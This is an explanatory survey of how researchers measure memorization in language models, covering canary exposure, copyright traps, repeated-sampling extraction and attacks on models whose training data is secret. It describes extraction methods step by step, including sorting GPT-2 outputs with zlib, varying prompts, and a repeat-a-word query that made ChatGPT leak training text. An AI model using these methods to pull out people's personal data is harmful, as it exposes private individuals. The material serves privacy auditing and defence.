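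The published scores are also hard to reconcile with the formula. The name of Leon Jaworski, the Watergate prosecutor, has a score of 3.0 after the words "special prosecutor". A name counted as extractable only if its probability was above 0.01. If the score were a plain ratio, the model would therefore write his name after more than one in 300 random passages, which is hard to believe. The scores may be averages per token, but the paper doesn't say so.

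### Strings that follow unrelated prompts

A string that a model produces after many unrelated prompts may be harmless, as "and consideration" is. A private phone number produced this way would be an especially serious leak, because anyone could obtain it without knowing the text that preceded it in the training data.

Prior-aware memorization treats the two cases alike. Since P(s | p) can't exceed 1, the ratio can't exceed 1 / P(s). Suppose the threshold n is 100, and a model outputs Dana Reyes's number in 2% of its responses to random prompts. Even if the model always outputs the number after its true prefix, the ratio is only 1 / 0.02 = 50, so the number doesn't count as memorized. Another number that the model also always outputs after its true prefix, but in only one in a million responses to random prompts, has a ratio of a million and does count. The evaluator would report the number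 that is harder to extract and dismiss the easier one.

Tiwari and colleagues argue that common personal information "lacks the uniqueness required for meaningful violations", and compare this to plausible deniability. The argument works for a common name, since the output "John Smith" doesn't identify a particular John Smith, but not for a phone number, which belongs to one person even if it appears on a thousand pages. They say their measure is for auditing known texts and does not bound what an attacker could extract. Their criterion tests whether a model needs a particular prefix to produce a string, which is narrower than testing whether it memorized the string.

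Comparing the number with others in the same format can still reveal the memorization. If the model outputs 555-0142 after random prompts far more often than 555-0143 or 555-0199, it has probably learned that number from its training data, even though the number fails the prior-aware test.

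## Canaries and the exposure measure

Comparing 555-0142 with other numbers in the same format shows more clearly whether the model memorized it if the evaluator picked the number at random and put it into the training data. The evaluator then knows every number that could have been picked and that each was equally likely, whereas nobody knows exactly which numbers could have taken the place of a real phone number. A model trained without the planted number should on average rank it no higher than the alternatives, so the evaluator can measure memorization without finding matched controls or retraining the model.

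Such a planted string is called a canary, after the birds that miners used to detect gas.

### From rank to exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced the method, which has four steps:

1. Choose a sentence with a gap, such as "The random number is …", and a list of candidates to fill it, in this case all nine-digit strings.
2. Draw one candidate at random and insert the completed sentence into the training data, once or several times.
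3. Train the model in the same way as the version intended for use.
4. Rank all the candidates by the probability that the model gives them after the same opening words.

In their example, the canary was 281265017, and the model was a small one trained on five megabytes of financial news. The canary ranked first out of a billion candidates and was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, 281265117, which differs by one digit.

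Exposure converts the rank into bits:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

For a nine-digit number, log₂(1,000,000,000) is about 29.9, which gives these values:

| Rank of the canary | Exposure | Chance of ranking this high without memorization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 bits | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 19.9 bits | 1 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 bits | 1 in 1,000 |
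| 500,000,000 | 1.0 bit | 1 in 2 |

Each extra bit of exposure halves the number of guesses someone working down the ranking needs to reach the canary. The maximum exposure depends on the number of candidates. For a four-digit code it is 13.3 bits, so an exposure of 13 means the code is at or very near the top of the ranking. A nine-digit number with the same exposure has more than 100,000 candidates ahead of it.

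A high rank doesn't mean that the model will output the canary. In the example above, the canary began with 2, but the model's most probable first digit was 0, so greedy decoding would have produced a different number. Exposure also doesn't show how much more probable the canary is than the other candidates. An exposure of 10 means only that the canary ranked in the top thousandth, although Carlini and colleagues describe such a canary as 1,000 times more likely than another random phrase.

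Scoring a billion candidates takes a lot of computation, so evaluators usually score a random sample. If 10 of 10,000 sampled alternatives are at least as probable as the canary, its exposure is about log₂(10,000/10), or 10 bits. If none is, the evaluator knows only that the exposure is probably above 13 bits. To estimate higher values, Carlini and colleagues fitted a curve to the sampled scores and extended it beyond them. The estimate can exceed the true maximum, but it was still informative when it did. With about 2³⁰ candidates, the maximum is about 30 bits, and a search guided by the model's probabilities always recovered the canary when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31.

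### Exposure without memorization

A canary can have an exposure above zero even if the model has not memorized it. In *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, Jagielski (2023) works out what exposures to expect from a model that has memorized nothing. Each canary is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the median exposure is 1 and a quarter of canaries score above 2. The mean is about 1.44 because a few canaries rank very high by luck, so Jagielski recommends using the median.

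By the same reasoning, one unseen canary in eight reaches an exposure of 3 by chance. Carlini and colleagues report that their canary had an exposure of 3 after one pass through the training data, and take this as the beginning of memorization. That score is weak evidence on its own, but the exposure of 8 after three passes is much stronger, since only one unseen canary in 256 would score so high. A median exposure of 3 across hundreds of canaries would also be convincing.

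Jagielski also connects exposure to differential privacy, a property of some training methods that limits how much any one example can change the model. A smaller value of its parameter, ε, means stronger privacy, because no test can flag training examples more than e^ε times as often as unseen ones. Suppose a large set of canaries has a median exposure of 4. A test that flags every string at least as probable as the median canary catches half of the canaries and one in 16 of the unseen strings. The ratio is 8, so ε must be at least ln 8, or about 2.1. If each canary appeared ten times in the training data, the evaluator has to divide this bound by ten, because ε describes the effect of a single copy. These figures also need a correction for sampling error.

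### The rank test and its guarantee

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), who object to controls collected after training, accept canaries as sound evidence that a developer used certain data. They give the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit identifier to each article. To test a model, the publisher ranks the true identifier among all the possible ones and concludes that the model trained on it if it is among the top k. The false positive rate has a simple limit:

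false positive rate ≤ k / number of candidates

This holds because the publisher drew the identifier at random, independently of any model whose training did not involve it. At most k candidates can occupy such a model's top k places, however the model ranks them, so the chance that the identifier is among them is at most k divided by the number of candidates. This bound applies to every such model, so it also applies on average over the models the developer might have trained. With a billion candidates, a test that requires a place in the top 10 million has a false positive rate of at most 1%.

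The guarantee fails if the draw wasn't random. Someone who makes up a "random" number may choose one with a pattern, such as 123123123, which a model could rank highly without having seen it. An unpublished draft of an article is not a random alternative to the published version either, because the published version is usually more polished. A dishonest publisher could look up the model's top-ranked identifier and claim to have planted it, so a court would want a record of the draw dated before the model was trained.

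The guarantee also fails if the canary appears on other websites, as the name Harry Potter does, because a model could then learn it without training on the article. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest putting a meaningless string in the hidden code of a web page, where few people will see it but automated crawlers will read it.

The limit applies to one canary tested once. An evaluator who plants 100 canaries and reports only the highest exposure should expect around 6 or 7 even if the model has memorized none of them.

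### What the first canaries found

Carlini and colleagues tested several kinds of model, all much smaller than today's. A translation model trained on 100,000 pairs of English and Vietnamese sentences fully memorized a planted social security number that appeared four times. Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence in an email, memorized much less. Its training data contained billions of words from users' messages, and a canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10.

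The researchers also used canaries to test defences. In one model, a canary had an exposure of 31 after ordinary training, but between 1.1 and 3.2 after training with the same optimizer and differential privacy. Exposure stayed low even when ε was far too large to guarantee meaningful privacy. Each figure comes from one canary, so the differences among the low values could easily be chance.

To check that their results didn't depend on artificial insertions, the researchers trained separate models on the emails of individual Enron employees who had sent credit card or social security numbers. They recovered three of the ten numbers they tested. One was a social security number with an exposure of 32, but they couldn't recover a credit card number with an exposure of 36. A 16-digit card number has far more possible values, so its maximum exposure is about 53 bits, compared with 30 for a social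 security number. Exposures are therefore comparable only between secrets with the same number of possible values. The guarantee doesn't strictly apply to these real numbers because they weren't chosen at random for the test.

### Codes planted in fine-tuning data

In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, OpenAI researchers Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) tested how much such results depend on the way a canary is planted. They fine-tuned models to rewrite rough emails as formal ones. Some training examples were canaries, in which the formal version ended with a random four-digit code and the rough version had "[redacted]" in its place. The model could produce the code only by associating it with the rest of the email, such as the sender's name.

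The codes became more probable well before the models could generate them. After eight appearances, the median exposure in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, was 4. This means a typical code ranked about 625th out of 10,000, far too low for greedy decoding to produce it. After 16 appearances, exposure reached its maximum and greedy decoding often produced the code. Counting only generated codes would have missed the earlier rise in probability, which would already have reduced the number of guesses needed by someone able to check them.

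The results were very different when the rough email also contained the code. The researchers repeated this comparison with GPT-OSS-20B, a larger open model that they trained to classify bank customers' questions. With the code hidden from the input during training, median exposure reached its maximum of 13.3 by 16 appearances. With the code visible, it was still below 1.2 after 64 appearances, close to the value expected from a model that had never seen the code. The model had learned to copy the code from the input instead of memorizing it, and when the researchers put a different code in the input, the model copied that one every time.

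This is the copying problem from the "repeat after me" experiment, so an auditor should leave the secret out of the prompt. If the secrets appear in the input during training for the canaries but not for the real records, the audit will understate the risk to the real records. Codes that the model had to decode, for example from binary, generally gave results between the two extremes.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also varied when the canaries appeared. They used eight appearances per canary and two schedules for the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model's weights. The table gives the median exposure in GPT-OSS-20B:

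| Position of the canaries | Constant learning rate | Learning rate falling towards zero |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth of training | 3.68 | 8.76 |
| Middle fifth | 8.74 | 8.16 |
| Last fifth | 13.29 | 1.32 |

With a constant learning rate, later canaries left a stronger trace because the model had less time to forget them. With a falling learning rate, the last canaries arrived when training hardly changed the weights. An auditor who planted canaries only at the end could therefore report either the maximum exposure or almost none, depending on the learning rate schedule.

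Canaries can also affect one another's exposure. In the same model, codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every canary appeared four times. When the training data also contained canaries with more appearances, the median for codes that appeared four times rose to the maximum. The frequent canaries may lead the model to learn the codes at the end of similar records, although the experiments don't establish the mechanism. Planting many canaries to get precise statistics can thus make each one look more vulnerable than a lone secret would be.

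### Planted text in pretraining

Researchers trained the *Hubble* models in pairs to study the effects of planting text during pretraining. The models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair was trained only on ordinary web text, and the other was also trained on planted book passages, biographies, chats and test questions. The researchers randomly assigned each planted item to appear between 0 and 256 times and removed matching documents from the web text.

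Randomly assigning the number of copies serves the same purpose as randomly drawing a canary. A Wikipedia passage doesn't have a list of equally likely alternatives, but passages assigned zero copies are fair controls for those assigned four because chance alone determined which passages went into each group.

Some effects matched those in the fine-tuning experiments. Wikipedia passages that appeared four times were measurably more probable in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, but a difference in verbatim generation appeared only at 16 copies. In a 1-billion-parameter model, text planted only in the first quarter of training was not memorized by the final model, while text planted in the last quarter was easier to extract than text spread throughout training.

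The amount of other training data mattered too. With the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than those trained on 100 billion. A developer who plants ten copies of a canary in a small trial run may therefore overestimate the risk in the full run.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether planted texts affect one another. *Hubble* trained three extra models, each with planted text from only one category (copyright, privacy or test questions), and found that the categories barely affected one another. But this check wouldn't show whether texts within a category, such as two biographies, do. The planted text also made up at most 0.08% of the training tokens, whereas in the other study 64 canaries, each appearing 16 times, made up about a tenth of the bank-question examples. Interference seems most likely when many canaries share a format and take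 up a large part of a small dataset.

### Copyright traps

In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tested whether inserting generated text into a book can reveal that a model was trained on that book, much as a mapmaker adds a fake street to catch copyists. They used Llama 2 7B to generate sequences of 25, 50 or 100 tokens and inserted a different one into each of several thousand out-of-copyright books, up to 1,000 times per book. The books then became part of the training data for CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens. For comparison, they generated more sequences in the same way and left them out of the training data.

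Short and medium-length traps were undetectable even after 100 repetitions. For 100-token traps repeated 1,000 times, detection reached an AUC of 0.75, meaning a planted trap scored better than an unused one in 75% of random pairings. Unpredictable traps were easier to detect than predictable ones, with an AUC of about 0.8 compared with 0.65.

This would be of limited use to an individual author. If the scores of planted and unused traps follow bell curves of equal width, a test with that AUC and a 1% false positive rate would detect fewer than one trap in ten. Repeating a 100-token trap 1,000 times also adds 100,000 tokens, about the average length of the books themselves. Meeus and colleagues suggest hiding traps in web pages or spreading them over a large collection such as a news archive.

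Zhang and colleagues point out that the study doesn't limit the false positive rate for a single claim. An author could limit it by generating 1,000 traps, planting one chosen at random, and ranking it among all 1,000. Counting only a top-ten rank as a positive result would keep the false positive rate to at most 1%.

A developer who removes repeated passages before training would also remove most copies of a repeated trap. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* therefore proposes planting the trap once, along with altered versions of it. Training on the altered versions can strengthen the model's memory of the original, much as fine-tuning on damaged copies of a news article did in experiments by Liu and colleagues.

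### Invented documents

A random code is easy to analyse but doesn't resemble a news report. In *FICTIONALQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) planted whole documents instead. They had GPT-4o invent events, with people and places, and describe each event in styles such as a news article, an encyclopedia entry and a blog post. They then fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text, and held back some of the fiction.

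The models completed almost none of the held-back invented documents at any stage, but with repeated training they learned to reproduce the last 50 tokens of those they trained on. An exact 50-token completion is therefore good evidence of verbatim memorization here, even though the text is natural enough for a language model to learn quickly.

Testing for memorized facts was harder. Training on the documents raised the models' scores on multiple-choice questions about the invented events, but it raised their scores almost as much on questions about events that weren't in the documents. The models may have learned what kinds of names and details GPT-4o tends to invent, or the stories may overlap more than the researchers intended. An evaluator who asked only about events in the training data would have mistaken some of this general improvement for memorization.

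The problem arises because nobody drew the details at random. If an evaluator picked the year of an invented festival at random from a list of 100 years and then ranked all 100, the rank test would apply again. A correct answer could still come from luck, but the evaluator would know the probability of that.

### Which canary to plant

Carlini and colleagues found that the exact format of a canary had little effect on their results, but the type of random content mattered. The later results on visible and hidden codes show that the finding about format doesn't always hold. Changing the wording around a secret may well have little effect, but letting the model read the secret in its input changes what it has to learn.

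*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, by Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues at Google (2026), provides the most direct comparison of canary designs. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on Enron emails together with one of several kinds of canary. These included random tokens, real Enron emails held back from the rest of the data, a template filled with invented personal details, and a rare pair of tokens repeated 30 times. Their own design used emails that the model had written at a high temperature, a setting that makes improbable words more common. For each kind, they planted 3,000 canaries and kept another 3,000 as controls.

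One of their two tests was membership inference. In the other, they gave the model the first 50 tokens of each canary and checked how closely it reproduced the next 10. They subtracted the number of unseen canaries the model completed from the number of planted ones it completed, so that predictable endings wouldn't count as memorization. They left the repeated token pairs out of this test because their continuations are obvious.

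The best canary design depended on the test. Very unusual emails, generated at a temperature of 3, were the easiest to detect by membership inference. Less unusual emails, generated at temperatures between 0.8 and 1.5, worked better for reproduction than every other type of canary, including the real emails. Random tokens look much like the temperature-3 emails to a human reader, but they did poorly in membership inference unless they appeared 30 times. The generated emails probably did better because they still follow patterns the model has already learned, so it has less to learn.

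An auditor who planted only random tokens would therefore have underestimated how much the model could memorize. Using the strongest design would have overestimated the risk to an ordinary email, though a developer may want that from a worst-case test. The comparison covers one dataset and one main fine-tuning method, which trains a small set of added weights. In further tests, models with more trainable weights were better at memorizing canaries that were more random, so the ranking of designs may change with the model.

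A canary's design also has to suit what the company releases. Some companies keep the model private and publish only text it has generated, where a very strange canary may leave little trace. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) reports better detection with canaries that begin like the real data and end improbably. When Mitchell and colleagues trained a second model on the generated text and tested it, their own canaries worked better than this type.

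A developer who doesn't want to be tested could also remove conspicuous canaries before training, and so pass the audit without protecting anyone's data. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility of such filtering. In its experiments with DNA sequences, length alone would identify the canaries, since they had 64 letters and the real sequences had 256.

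Even a well-hidden canary may be unlike the real data a model memorizes. In *Secrets Everywhere*, Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026) studied models that predict where a person will go next. They compared each person's recorded movements with plausible alternatives from people with similar habits, and found strong signs of memorization for up to 85% of records in some settings. These scores did not correlate with the models' exposure on planted canaries. The models memorized regular routines most strongly, whereas canaries are deliberately irregular.

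The result may not carry over to phone numbers, which are as arbitrary as canaries and don't help much in predicting other text. It is more relevant to a person's habits or medical history, which a language model could learn partly because they resemble other people's. Low exposure on random codes is weak evidence that this kind of information is safe.

A planted phone record can closely resemble a real one. The evaluator could copy the layout of the company's customer records, invent a name, and draw the number at random from those with a suitable area code. If real customers' numbers appear between one and 20 times in the training data, the canaries should too, at similar points in training. A canary that appears once would understate the risk to a customer whose number appears 20 times, and one that appears 1,000 times would overstate the risk to every customer.

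## One attempt or many

Repeated sampling can find memorized text that a single greedy test misses, but it also gives text that was not in the training data more chances to appear.

### A near miss under greedy decoding

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, by Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, includes an example from the Wikipedia entry on the Japanese handball player Yoshihiro Nikawadori. Given the entry's opening, Pythia 12B wrote under greedy decoding that he competed in the 1984 Summer Olympics, but the year in the training text is 1988. From this one output, an evaluator would record a failed extraction and might conclude that the model made up the date. But when the model sampled from its 40 most probable tokens at each step, it had a 9% chance of producing the true 50-token suffix, with the right year.

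In another passage, the model ranked the true token first at 49 of 50 positions and second at the remaining one. Greedy decoding chose the wrong token at that position, while sampling had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the whole suffix.

### How many attempts it takes

Hayes and colleagues replace the yes or no of a greedy test with two numbers. A passage is extractable with n attempts at probability p if the model, given the true prefix each time, has at least a probability p of producing the exact suffix at least once in n attempts. Let q be the chance of success per attempt, which is the generation probability of the suffix. One attempt fails with probability 1 − q, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so

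P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Solving for n gives the number of attempts needed, rounded up:

n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

Suppose a model prints Dana Reyes's phone number in 1% of its outputs, so q = 0.01. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, an attacker needs n = log(0.05) / log(0.99) = 298.1 attempts, which rounds up to 299. The first success takes 100 attempts on average, but an attacker who stops at 100 has only a 63% chance of seeing the number.

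| Chance per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | about 693,000 | about 3 million |

For small q, a 95% chance takes about 3/q attempts.

The evaluator can calculate q by feeding the true text through the model once, instead of generating 299 outputs. Hayes and colleagues checked this on 250 Wikipedia passages by also generating 1,000 outputs for each, and the two methods agreed.

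If a service doesn't reveal token probabilities, the evaluator has to count successes instead. If none of 299 attempts succeeds, q is probably below 1%, which is only weak reassurance. The formula also assumes that every attempt uses the same prompt, since q can differ between prompts.

### Results with repeated sampling

Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 Enron emails from the training data of the Pythia models, using 50-token prefixes and 50-token suffixes. The last column sets no limit on the number of attempts:

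| Model | Greedy decoding | Repeated sampling, maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% |

The sampling rate passed the greedy rate after far fewer attempts. When each passage needed a 90% chance of success, this took 40 attempts for Pythia 12B and 150 for Pythia 1B. The choice of test can also change which model has the higher rate. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but a lower sampling rate at every number of attempts and required chance of success.

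The greedy rate can also overstate how much sampling extracts in a few attempts. Suppose a model gives each of a passage's 50 tokens a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding produces the passage every time, but sampling produces it only about once in 194 attempts, because 0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.005. For Pythia 2.8B, the sampling rate reached the greedy rate only after about 17 attempts when a passage needed a 50% chance of appearing to count as extracted, and after about 169 when it needed a 99.9% chance. The greedy tests in model release reports may therefore overstate what ordinary users see when they ask once or twice.

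Repeated attempts also recover more personal data. *PII-Scope* (2024) prompted GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open model, with the text that preceded each email address in its training data. The best single query recovered 15.6% of the addresses, while 256 sampled queries recovered 39.0% at least once. Some of that increase may come from lucky guesses, since 256 queries give the model many chances to guess the right address format.

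### Varying the prompt and the model

An attacker can also change the prompt or try a different version of the model. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2025) counts a passage as extracted if any combination of prompt and model reproduces it. It tests 100,000 sequences from the training data of the Pythia models, mostly with 50-token prompts and 50-token completions.

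Longer prompts worked better on average, but some passages appeared only with shorter ones. Masking or deleting random tokens in the prompt, or putting a random string in front of it, lowered the success rate but extracted a few passages that the intact prompt missed. Small changes like these raised the total by more than 20%. Trying several checkpoints of the same model raised it by up to 1.5 times. Varying two of the three factors (prompt, model size and checkpoint) extracted two to three times as much as the basic attack, and varying all three extracted still more, though with diminishing gains.

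In a separate test on 2,000 personal details, the best single model produced 22.16% of them. Combining model sizes raised this to 30.97%, and combining checkpoints to 33.07%. Removing duplicates from the training data lowered extraction rates, but combined attacks still extracted much more than single ones.

With the same amount of compute, a well-chosen mixture of smaller models and shorter prompts extracted more training data than the largest model with the longest prompt. One reason is that models of different sizes memorize partly different text. For example, Pythia 6.9B reproduced many passages that Pythia 12B did not.

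The increase from checkpoints may be smaller for commercial models. Pythia's developers released 154 checkpoints per model, all trained on the same data in the same order, while successive versions of a commercial chatbot may differ in their training data. More and colleagues acknowledge this difference.

They also consider the objection that with enough prompt variations every sentence might become extractable. In response, they cite earlier studies, including the compression test that later gave a false positive on Jalen Brunson's remark. That false positive weakens their answer, and running the same variations on unseen passages would be a better test of the objection. The objection probably matters little for exact 50-token completions, because models so rarely complete unseen passages of that length. It matters more for the personal details, which are shorter and counted as extracted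 if they appeared anywhere in the next 100 tokens.

### More chances for unseen text

The attempt formula also applies to text that was not in the training data. If a model is equally likely to produce any number of a given length, 100,000 attempts will almost certainly produce a particular four-digit phone extension but have only about a 1% chance of producing a particular seven-digit number.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, provide a clear example, though they draw a different lesson from it. They studied unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it no longer reveals chosen information. In one experiment, they asked Llama 3.2 1B questions about invented authors and counted how often at least one answer was right:

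| Model | 1 attempt | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the answers | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| Same model after unlearning with a method called NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| Never trained on the answers | 16.9% | 62.2% |

The researchers conclude that most unlearning methods give only an illusion of forgetting. But a model with nothing to forget scored 62.2%, so most of the unlearned model's 74.5% is not evidence of retained information. The difference between the two models grew from about 4 percentage points to 12, which supports the narrower claim that repeated sampling can reveal information a single attempt misses.

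Their own unlearning method scored 4.1% after 128 attempts. That is far below the score of the model that never saw the answers, so the method may have taught the model to avoid correct answers instead of removing the information.

In another test, the question was which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. A model trained without the article gave a meaningless answer under greedy decoding, but one of its 64 sampled answers was the correct number, 669, which is easy to guess because it is so close to 666.

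Longer text is much harder to produce by chance, but a model given unlimited attempts can still produce some long passages it never saw in training. Cooper and colleagues report that 10.4% of their unseen 50-token Wikipedia passages had some chance of appearing when OLMo 2 32B sampled from its 40 most probable tokens. All of these would count as extracted if attempts were unlimited. The maximum rates for the Enron emails also assume unlimited attempts, so they should not be read as memorization rates.

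Hayes and colleagues did compare seen and unseen emails at fixed numbers of attempts. Within 500,000 attempts, 4.4% of the Enron emails had at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 0.3% of emails from a spam collection that the model had not seen. The spam emails are again a poor match for the Enron emails, so the gap might be smaller with unseen business emails.

### Memorized text that nobody can extract

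Even strong evidence of memorization may not indicate a practical threat. Llama 3.1 70B assigned passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* probabilities above the memorization threshold of 10⁻²¹. A passage at that threshold needs about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing, which would take almost seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

Cooper and colleagues also calculated how much of the book would appear, with at least 95% probability, within 100,000 attempts per passage. To meet that condition, a passage must have a probability of at least about 1 in 33,000 of being generated on each attempt. 12.3% of the book met it verbatim, or 18.7% allowing up to five token edits. Using the 68.5% figure to estimate what this much sampling could extract would overstate the verbatim amount more than fivefold.

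Beam search can extract text with much less computation than repeated sampling. The version that Cooper and colleagues developed for near-copies used about as much computation as 20 samples and produced 800 continuations per passage. These included the true text for passages covering 10.4% of the book, almost as much as 100,000 samples would reach. Some of these passages, covering 1.8% of the book, would probably not have appeared in 100,000 samples at all. An attacker without a copy of the book would still have to pick the right continuation out of 800. Taking only the top-ranked one recovered 6.1% of the book.

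An attacker also cannot always extract the personal data a model has memorized. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned four small models on data containing 800 planted email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated between 1 and 50 times. Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B revealed at least half of the values that appeared ten times, while Gemma 3 1B revealed that share only of values that appeared 50 times. VaultGemma 1B, which Google had pretrained with differential privacy, revealed fewer than half even at 50 appearances. Scores that distinguished trained values from unseen ones did not reliably show which individual values an attacker could extract.

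### A definition with two conditions

Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a narrower meaning for "extractable memorization". The evaluator fixes a method of extraction, a budget of n attempts and an acceptable chance of failure, such as 5%. A text is extractably memorized if it meets both of these conditions:

1. Its score is above a threshold set by comparison with matched unseen text.
2. The method produces the text within the budget, with no more than the accepted chance of failure. The method can be sampling or another procedure of similar cost.

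The bus route fails the first condition, because a model that never saw the article also produced the number. Most of the memorized text in *The Da Vinci Code* fails the second condition.

The length of the text largely determines which condition is harder to meet. In the Wikipedia tests with a false positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold for 10-token suffixes was so high that a suffix that usually takes two or three attempts to generate would not count as memorized, even though anyone could obtain it. The threshold for 50-token suffixes was much lower, corresponding to about 335,000 attempts, so a budget of 100,000 attempts was the stricter requirement.

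Failing the second condition doesn't make a text safe permanently, because a longer prompt or fine-tuning may bring it within the budget.

### Who should set the budget

Cooper and colleagues use 100,000 attempts only as an illustration. Hayes and colleagues deliberately don't recommend values for n and p, because a risk that is acceptable for a stock phrase may be unacceptable for personal data. They suggest estimating how many queries an attacker could afford and setting rate limits that allow fewer queries than extraction requires.

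By that standard, 100,000 attempts is a small number for an attack on one person. More and colleagues report that in September 2024 OpenAI's cheapest paid tier allowed 500 GPT-4 queries per minute, enough to make 100,000 attempts in under three and a half hours. Rate limits don't apply to a model whose weights anyone can download. A whole novel has thousands of 50-token passages, so making 100,000 attempts at each would take hundreds of millions of queries.

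The attacker's ability to recognize the right answer matters too. If a model prints Dana Reyes's number in 1% of its outputs, the other 99% may contain plausible invented numbers. Hayes and colleagues point out that attackers can often check phone and credit card numbers by other means, but each check takes time and may attract attention. An attacker who can make thousands of queries but only ten phone calls gains little from the extra queries unless the real number appears more often than any single invented one.

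In copyright cases, courts may set the limit on attempts. Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting it is "straightforward", although they consider this unsatisfying as policy. It would be hard to call a passage that takes 100,000 attempts straightforward to extract, but no specific number has legal force. If a model contains a copy, making or downloading the model could infringe copyright, even if nobody prompts it for the text. In 2025, a Munich court found that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, while an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not contain copies of the photographs at issue. US courts have not yet decided the question.

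In practice, the developer who runs the audit usually decides how many attempts to count. Meta's auditing software, described in *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025), lets users choose between greedy decoding and sampling and apply different thresholds to the same results. Developers have an interest in counting few attempts, since this lowers the reported risk. They would reduce this problem by publishing extraction rates for several numbers of attempts, from one to a million, alongside the rates for matched unseen text. This would take little extra computation, because one calculation of q for each passage gives the result for any number of attempts.

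## Models whose training data is secret

Only someone with access to the training data can run such an audit, and most companies keep the training data of their commercial models secret. Outside researchers have instead searched for suspicious outputs on the web, or in public text that probably overlaps with the secret data. When they find a match, they still have to argue that the model could hardly have produced the text without training on it.

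### GPT-2 and the developer's confirmation

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, searched the web first and then had the developer check the results. OpenAI had released GPT-2 but not its training data, 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Since those pages were public, a search engine should find much of what the model had memorized. The team worked in four steps:

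1. They generated 600,000 texts of 256 tokens each. For a third of them the model had no prompt, for another third it had no prompt but a setting that made the openings more varied, and for the rest it continued 5 to 10 tokens from a web page.
2. They sorted each set in six ways meant to bring memorized text to the top. From the top 1,000 of each list they picked 100 texts, leaving out near-duplicates. This gave 1,800 candidates.
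3. One of four authors searched Google for each candidate and marked it as memorized if a non-trivial part of it exactly matched a web page.
4. They sent all 1,800 candidates to OpenAI, whose researchers searched the training data for them.

This confirmed 604 distinct texts, about a third of the candidates.

The sorting method made a large difference. The simplest one put the texts with the highest probability first. Most of its false positives were a phrase repeated over and over, such as "I love you", because language models tend to give repetition a high probability. A better method compared the probability with how small zlib, a common compression program, could make the text. Repetitive text compresses well, so it moved down the list. These are the numbers of memorized texts among 100 candidates:

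| Sorted by | No prompt | No prompt, varied openings | Web-page prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability alone | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Comparison with a smaller GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Comparison with zlib | 59 | 46 | 67 |

These figures measure how well the sorting worked, not how often GPT-2 leaks its training data, because the team examined only texts from near the top of each list.

OpenAI's search also showed only that a text was in the training data, not that GPT-2 had memorized it. The 604 confirmed texts included 10 lists of numbers, some of which GPT-2 could probably have written without memorizing any particular page. Another 35 contained random identifiers or encoded data, for which memorization is the only plausible explanation. The search looked for a candidate's three-word sequences close together in the data, so a few of the confirmed texts may not be exact copies.

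### A stand-in for the training data

Few outsiders can ask a developer to search its training data, and searching the web by hand for thousands of outputs takes too long. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, automated the search. They combined four public text collections, including The Pile, into a nine-terabyte stand-in for the secret data and built a suffix array to search it. This method works to the extent that the secret training sets contain the same public web pages.

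They counted an output as memorized if at least 50 tokens in a row occurred in the corpus, unless the text was trivial, such as a list of numbers. They chose this length by checking news articles written after the largest training collections were created. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that to be safe. News articles are an imperfect guide because a language model's wording is more predictable than a journalist's, but the later tests of OLMo 2 32B on unseen Wikipedia passages support the choice.

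With about $200 worth of queries, the team got more than 10,000 distinct strings from ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) that passed this test. The longest had over 4,000 characters. The prompts asked the model to repeat a single word, so the text can't have come from the prompts.

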